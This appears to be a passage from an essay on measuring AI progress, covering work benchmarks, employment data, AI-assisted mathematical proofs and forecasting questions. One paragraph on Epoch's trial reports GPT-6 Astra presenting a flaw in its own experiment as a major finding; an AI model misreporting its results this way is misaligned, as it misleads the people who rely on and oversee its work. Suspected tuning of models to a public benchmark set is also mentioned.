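Some of the rise since October 2025 came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first systems had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because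 they had the same tools, though the Center raised the budget per project from $50 to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

That budget also affects whether anyone would use the AI. If Fable 5 spent all $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average. The real cost was probably lower, because the Center set the cap so that most projects would finish below it. Clients would probably also lower the cost by giving the AI only the kinds of work it does well, but they would have to pay someone to check which results were good.

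The score also depends on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by price. Half the projects cost clients $200 or less, but a few very expensive ones raised the average far above that. An AI that could do only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but would earn at most about a sixth of the money. The automation rate is closer to Nilsson's fraction, while the share of money earned is closer to the charter's "economically valuable work".

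When the index was launched, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Some newer failures are harder to spot. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator has to open the model in the right software to notice the flaws.

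AI judges tend to miss such problems. The Center built one and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models, it passed far more projects than people did, 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center concluded that an AI judge can track relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring how much work AI can do.

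The Center also found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A popular forecasting method, which describes a model by the length of the human tasks it can complete, works well for coding but poorly for the varied work in RLI.

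The researchers left out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The index is probably easier for AI without client conversations, but probably harder without back-end programming, which the evaluation platform could not display.

### GDPval and other task benchmarks

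AI scores much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the RLI. OpenAI chose 44 largely digital occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, and had experts write 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task might be to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment or write up an insurance investigation. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's, and the main score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, while the best RLI score was 4%.

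The two benchmarks measure different parts of remote work. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours and mostly end in a document or spreadsheet. RLI projects take about 29 hours and often end in a video, a 3D model or a piece of music, which current models handle less well. RLI uses work that clients bought, while experts wrote the GDPval tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* adds that GDPval is limited to self-contained tasks that need little unwritten knowledge of the workplace. In both benchmarks the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, so neither tests whether it can ask a client for clarification.

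A high GDPval score may also overstate what a model can do on new tasks. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help build AI systems, wrote an extension that it keeps private. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on the extension. Fable 5 dropped less, from 78.6% to 65.3%. The private tasks may be harder, but that alone would not explain why Fable 5 scored lowest of five leading models on the public tasks and highest on the private ones. Some developers have probably tuned their models to the public set, as Ng warned would happen with any fixed set of questions.

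Other benchmarks fall between GDPval and RLI. APEX-Agents, also from Mercor, gives models tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files mixed in with unrelated ones. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They argue that AI will have most of its effect in a few fields, such as chip design and biology, because many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark covers only such fields. This is a reasonable way to compare expensive models, but it does not measure how much of everyone's work machines can do, which was Nilsson's question.

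Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to cover that wider range. They asked people who hold the jobs to judge AI's work on more than 3,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 17,000 evaluations. AI performed well and was improving quickly on a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. If progress is that even, the share of tasks AI can do may rise steadily in nearly every job without reaching 100% in any of them.

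### Epoch's trials on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. In the first trial, in February 2026, AI failed all the tasks of one researcher, Anson Ho. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, where the AI had trouble with the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho gives a 10% chance that an AI would manage this whole task, however slowly, by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

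In October Epoch extended the trial to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research, and held the models to the standard it expects of staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the items on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The models may also have earned the easier marks. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about those models. A manager who trusted the write-up would have been misled, and would have had to check the experiment itself to find the error.

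Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task made sense for a test meant to find remaining gaps, but it has the same effect as revising Nilsson's list of jobs every ten years. If testers remove each task that AI masters, the score doesn't measure how much AI has mastered.

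In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although the two newest models led Epoch's index of general capabilities. Epoch is a small organisation whose staff judge the work themselves, so its standard may be unusually high, but employers do use their own standards to decide whether an AI gets the job.

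### Counting tasks and counting jobs

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of job, each made up of 20 tasks. AI's score depends on how the tasks it can do are spread across the jobs.

| What AI can do | Share of tasks | Share of whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of the 20 tasks in every job | 65% | 0% |
| All 20 tasks in 65 jobs and none in the other 35 | 65% | 65% |
| 19 of the 20 tasks in every job | 95% | 0% |

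In the first row, AI does most of the work if we count tasks and none of it if we count jobs. The third row shows that the share of tasks AI does can come close to 100% while the number of jobs it does stays at zero.

Real jobs are more varied than this, but the result is similar if the tasks AI can do are spread randomly across jobs. If AI has a 65% chance of being able to do any given task, independently of the others, it can do all 20 tasks in only about one job in 5,500 (0.65^20). It would need to be able to do about 97% of tasks before it could do half the jobs. Even if AI improved steadily at individual tasks, the number of jobs it could do would therefore stay negligible for years and then rise very fast.

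Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 has "almost" reached it. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Nilsson's fraction of jobs could therefore stay low even if everyone agreed with Mollick.

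### What has happened to employment

Economists found little overall effect of AI on employment up to early 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in March that unemployment had not risen systematically among the workers most exposed to AI.

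Young workers may be an exception. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Massenkoff and McCrory also saw hints of slower hiring of young people. Employers may find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss someone, and junior staff often do the well-defined tasks that AI does best. But interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies also affected these occupations, so economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

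All of these studies cover a period before the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show what those models will do to employment. They do show that high scores on work benchmarks can coexist with little change in the number of people at work. A small office illustrates why. Suppose 20 people each work 40 hours a week, 800 hours in all, and AI takes over 65% of the work:

- The remaining 280 hours would employ 7 people.
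- If checking and correcting the AI's work takes a quarter as long as doing it, that adds 130 hours, and the office needs about 10 people.
- If the office then cuts its prices and its orders double, it needs about 20 people again.

No job is fully automated in any of these cases, yet employment can halve or stay the same. Which happens depends on how much checking the work needs and how many more customers would buy it at a lower price, and neither the task count nor the job count measures either factor.

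Employers also discover that experienced staff know things nobody wrote down. *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* (Revell, 2026) reported in June that the carmaker had brought back about 300 veteran engineers after AI tools failed to solve its quality problems. Ford then came top of J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, for the first time in years. This example covers only one company and its particular tools, but a benchmark of self-contained tasks cannot reveal this kind of failure.

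### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast that AI would take over a particular job. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

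Image-reading programs improved quickly. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than four radiologists did on average. But radiologists did not become redundant. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His longer deadline passed in November 2026.

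One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to doctors and patients, supervise scans and teach. If AI read every image perfectly, about two-thirds of their present work would remain. Doctors may order more scans when results come back faster and cost less, and hospitals need someone to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole job from a forecast about one task, and anyone who followed his advice would have trained too few radiologists.

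### The arrival and indicator records

Forecasts of machines doing people's jobs are older than Nilsson's test. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That deadline passed more than forty years ago. In 2009 Nilsson more cautiously gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, and none of those dates has arrived yet. Hinton's forecast failed as a prediction about jobs.

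The failed forecasts were all about whole jobs, and steady progress on tasks would make such forecasts easy to get wrong. Partial scores have risen much faster. The best RLI score rose from about 4% in February 2026 to 15.8% in July, though some of that gain came from a better set-up.

Passing the full test would be strong evidence of general ability. A narrow machine could not work as a paralegal, a nurse and a tax inspector, so by the odds rule a single system that did all three jobs acceptably would almost certainly be general. Failing is much weaker evidence that a system isn't general, because an AI could fail at nursing only for lack of hands.

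The partial scores are better for ranking models than for judging how much work AI can do. Newer models have mostly scored higher on RLI, and even the flawed AI judge put them in nearly the right order. But in February 2026, someone reading the GDPval results would have thought that AI could do three-quarters of professional work, while someone reading the RLI results would have thought it could do almost none. At the time, few firms reported any effect on employment, but programmers were already using AI to write much of their code.

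## The Nobel-discovery test

Several researchers have treated discovery as a more telling test of a machine than ordinary paid work. A client can compare an AI's floor plan with one that a professional drew, but a discovery can't be checked this way because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

### Five versions of the test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unbuilt mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci based the Lovelace test on her remark. A machine passes if it produces something, such as a story or a proof, that its designers cannot explain even after studying its design and stored knowledge. The machine must be able to repeat the process, which rules out results caused by hardware faults.

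Requiring that a machine's designers be unable to explain its output was a demanding standard when programmers wrote every rule by hand. Today's neural networks learn billions of numerical settings from data, and their designers cannot fully explain how they produce even an ordinary sentence. The test therefore measures how well people understand a machine more than how original it is. A machine that passed could later fail if researchers found better ways to explain neural networks.

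Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that captured experts' knowledge, proposed a harder Turing test in 2003. The judge, an elite scientist, sets problems for a machine and an equally eminent colleague, and asks both for explanations and theories. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that growing computing power made such a machine inevitable. But passing would only show that a machine can discuss science as an expert does, which an expert can do for years without discovering anything.

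In 2016, Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, set the goal of building an AI by 2050 that can make Nobel-level scientific discoveries largely by itself. He later named this the Nobel Turing Challenge. Kitano argues that scientists can read only a small fraction of what their colleagues publish and often depend on luck, whereas an AI could generate large numbers of hypotheses and test them all. In the most ambitious version of the challenge, the AI works so much like a leading scientist that a prize committee might honour it without realising it is an AI.

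Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to about 1911, then seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Because the answer is known, judges would not have to wait decades to learn whether the discovery mattered. But by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had argued that gravity bends light, so a model with that cut-off would start with part of the answer. One later book in the training data would spoil the test, as would a question that hinted at curved space. The model would also have far less training text than today's models, so it might fail for that reason alone.

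In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, used Nobel winners as a yardstick for general ability. The essay describes an AI smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. This AI could prove unsolved theorems, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Amodei wrote that such an AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

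### The parts of a discovery and the AlphaFold prize

A discovery involves choosing the question, having the idea, doing the work, checking the result and receiving the credit. People and machines can divide these roles in many ways, so "AI made a discovery" may describe very different events.

Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had posed the problem about fifty years earlier. DeepMind's researchers designed the network and trained it on some 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. In 2020 the organisers of a long-running contest compared its predictions with laboratory results that the contestants had not seen. AlphaFold has since predicted about 200 million structures, far more than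 laboratories could have determined.

AlphaFold predicted a very large number of protein structures, but people chose the question and had the idea. It was an instrument, and the committee honoured the people who built it. The prize therefore shows that AI can be essential to Nobel-winning science, but AlphaFold does not meet Kitano's challenge.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Machines did much more in mathematics in 2026. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. One was whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's system proved that they can. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

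People chose the question and organised the search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down and others that they can. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used an AI tool to pass each group's most useful findings to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start.

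Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the main idea partly to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

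The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved related problems using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI says neither saw the work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

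The theorem is secure because its proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The written proof is less certain. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof does not confirm the written proof. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force, but their written proof was still incomplete. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the Clay Institute's rules require a published proof and a two-year wait in any case.

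### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Fourier transform

Both results are about how many steps a computation needs. The logic problem 3-SAT has *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and the task is to find a setting that satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. Around 1999, computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero.

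In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. For example, a method that took 2^(n/log n) steps, using logarithms to base 2, would need about 2^100 steps for 1,000 switches instead of 2^1000, which is far fewer but still too many to carry out. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes how an internal Claude model found the core of another refutation on 16 October with no human input. Because two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis, luck or one gifted user is unlikely to explain the result.

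The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated methods that took very slightly fewer steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers, where mathematicians widely believed *n* log *n* was the best possible. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, by Andreas Maier, OpenAI showed on 24 November that, in the standard mathematical model, the Fourier transform needs only about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps and no method can use fewer. For a million measurements, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors that could cancel the gain in practice.

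People had posed both questions and built the theory around them long before, and others simplified the 3-SAT proof afterwards. They seem to have done little in between. OpenAI released hundreds of results that October, most of which, Torres notes, came from a single prompt. (Torres gives the total as 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706.)

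### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The hypothesis became one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a member of staff had asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at proving the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that people had given Claude little but encouragement, and that the number theorist James Maynard saw no route from its methods to the full hypothesis. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that all the zeros are at least some fixed distance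 from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked that proof within weeks. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the full hypothesis.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge pursued a combination of two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument chains together many copies of a construction, and Claude suggested that for primes up to X the chain should be about √X long. Alpöge expected that suggestion to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

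Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, concluded that current AI could not have done this alone. According to the letter, Alpöge guided the work for months and found the opening, which supports Marcus's conclusion for this proof but does not show that the guidance was indispensable. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, could not say how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power. Giving other mathematicians the same model and budget would help separate the two.

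Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
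- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

Understanding has come more slowly. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that a version made at Anthropic with Claude cut the proof to about 478,000 lines within a week, after which it hardly shrank. A 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

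The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people understanding, so a pile of code does not qualify. That is an argument about the purpose of mathematics, and AI still helped establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true after 167 years of failed attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, makes a more useful distinction between a result's "first proof" and its "right proof". AI supplied the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no one has yet found the right one.

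### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes, and work on it won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A useful relative could be a major discovery.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. The dispute is about who had the idea, and the best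 way to settle it would be to examine a record of the prompts and the agents' work. Even if the finding was new, nobody knew in early October what the enzyme system does.

| Case | Question | Main idea | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | DeepMind's researchers | Blind comparison with laboratory results |
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, completed by AI | Lean |
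| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Computer scientists | AI | Lean |
| Fourier transform | Mathematicians and engineers | AI | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic's staff, to a disputed extent | Disputed | Function still unknown in October |

AI did most of the work in all six cases. In mathematics it has also begun to supply the main idea, but people posed all of the questions.

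### Why mathematics went first

A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Few mathematicians used to write proofs this way because, as *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes, the work was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. AI now does much of that work.

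Checking matters more as arguments grow longer. Rubinstein counted about 1.5 million statements that Alpöge's theorems depend on. If a model wrote that many and got each one right 99.999% of the time, the chance of making no mistakes would be about one in three million. With a checker, the model can find each error and try again, so an unreliable model can still produce a reliable proof. Developers can also use the checker's results as a clear training signal, since a proof either passes or fails.

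Progress was fast once these conditions were met. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, worked on 67 problems and slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician had suggested the problem. Disproving the conjecture required only one counterexample, which anyone with algebra software can check.

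In biology, hypotheses have to be tested in cells or patients, which don't respond any sooner because a model is faster. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. This weakens Kitano's case for generating hypotheses in bulk, unless machines learn to run the experiments too. In mathematics, the bottleneck is now understanding, which Tao calls digestion.

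### Where the test breaks

In 2014 Santo Fortunato and colleagues found that about 60% of Nobel Prizes in physics since 1985 had come more than twenty years after the discovery, compared with 11% before 1940. With a twenty-year delay, an AI would have to make its discovery by about 2030 to win by Kitano's date of 2050. The prize for AlphaFold came after only four years, but a test that depends on a committee's decision still cannot promptly show what machines can do.

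The science prizes also go only to people, with at most three winners for each prize, and organisations can win only the peace prize. A test that requires only a discovery "worthy of a Nobel Prize" avoids this rule, but then whoever claims the test has been passed judges the discovery instead of the committee.

A prize rewards importance as well as ability, and an important discovery can be easier to make than a less important one. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov won the 2010 physics prize for work on graphene, which they had isolated by peeling graphite with sticky tape. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was far harder, but it can never count because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Hard results are also not always useful. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather or the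 climate.

### The arrival and indicator records

Kitano's deadline is still 24 years away, and nobody has announced that an AI has passed Hassabis's 1911 test. Amodei's forecast has come closest to being tested. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not, as he described, but it has not shown that level of ability in most fields, and his best example from biology so far is disputed. He said only that such an AI could arrive by 2026, so the forecast would not be wrong if none arrived by then.

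Other forecasters expected mathematics to progress more slowly than it did, whereas Simon's 1958 theorem prediction had been far too early. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Its forecast was still 2035 just before the announcement, although Mowshowitz cautions that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Williams reports that Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

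The proofs are strong evidence of research ability where a machine can check the answer, but weaker evidence of ability in other work. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) observes that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, the opposite of what someone would expect if they thought great discoveries would be the last thing only humans could do. The best public models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff's research. The Navier–Stokes model was more capable and might have done better, but no one has published a test of it on that kind of work.

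## Milestone tests in surveys, forecasting questions and bets

Mathematicians had agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before AI proved it, so a computer could check the proof. Most milestone tests have no exact statement, so someone has to write down what counts as passing before anyone can forecast them or bet on them. The dates that forecasters give depend heavily on the wording.

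### From a loose test to a forecast

A forecasting question starts with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. Forecasters then give a date or odds. On Metaculus, each user spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site combines the answers. The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event an even chance of having happened. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, someone applies the criteria to settle the question, and the site scores each forecaster.

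Criteria can prove impossible to apply. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* opened in 2021, two years after the last Loebner contest. The median forecast from five people was July 2031, and Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "ambiguous".

Forecasts can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP. It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of the scenario. But a panellist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, and therefore that most would not, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, as the discussion under *Introducing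 LEAP* records.

### The question about "weakly general" AI

The most-quoted forecast of this kind comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question that has attracted about 1,800 forecasters. One system must do four things, each of which a typical college-educated person could do:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal |
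| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas |
| Exam | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university-entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game, which rules out a system that just sends each task to one of four separate programs.

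These criteria are far more precise than the phrase "weakly general", but they measure something narrower, since none of them involves paid work, research or a task lasting several days. The Winograd part was nearly met before the question opened, because a system had scored 90.1% on the original sentences two months earlier. Leading models learn from vast amounts of web text, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT papers, so a strict administrator could disqualify every model from the exam part, however well it did.

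The conversation part is the hardest to interpret. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, reconstructs the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay argues that conversation is the hardest of the four parts to pass because judges can look for a weak point and keep pressing on it. Metaculus administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so the undergraduates and paid participants who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person may not count as suitable judges.

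The word "reliably" is also a problem, because even a perfect imitator would fail nearly a third of the time. If judges could not tell a machine from a person, the machine would fool each judge half the time, and it would fool at least two of four judges in 11 out of 16 contests (69%).

### Four conditions at once

Suppose each of the four parts has an 80% chance of falling by a given date. If they are independent, the chance that all four have fallen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If they rise and fall together, because one improvement in AI would deliver all of them, it is 80%. It could be as low as 20% if the failures never overlapped. An invented example shows what this does to a median date:

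| Year | Each part | All four, if independent | All four, if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 13% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 24% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 66% | 90% |

The median for each part is year 1. The median for all four is also year 1 if they are perfectly correlated, but between years 4 and 5 if they are independent. The true median is probably in between, since better general models help with every part but each part has its own obstacles.

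When the parts are unequal, the least likely one matters most. If three of them have chances of 99%, 95% and 90% and the last has 40%, the joint chance is 34% if they are independent and at most 40% otherwise. The least likely part may not be the most difficult, because a task can also remain undone if nobody attempts it. One forecaster on the Metaculus question wrote that their main doubt was whether anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both language and games. After DeepMind presented Gato, one network that did both, in 2022, the forecaster moved their date from 2034 to 2026.

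### How the median moved

| When | Median date for "weakly general" AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| 2022, before the autumn | October 2042 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 |
| 2023 | January 2026 |
| February 2025 | 2026 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

The figures for 2020, early 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the October 2022 figure from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the December 2022 figure from New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). Later figures come from Metaculus itself. Before 2022, the median had moved later, with users following the question noting 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021.

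During 2022, the median forecast moved about fifteen years closer. DeepMind released Gato that May, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Between 2023 and October 2025, the median moved 21 months later even though models had improved enormously, probably because forecasters no longer doubted the technology but had begun to read the question's criteria more closely. Blockchain News reported that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick was saying leading models had already met several of these criteria.

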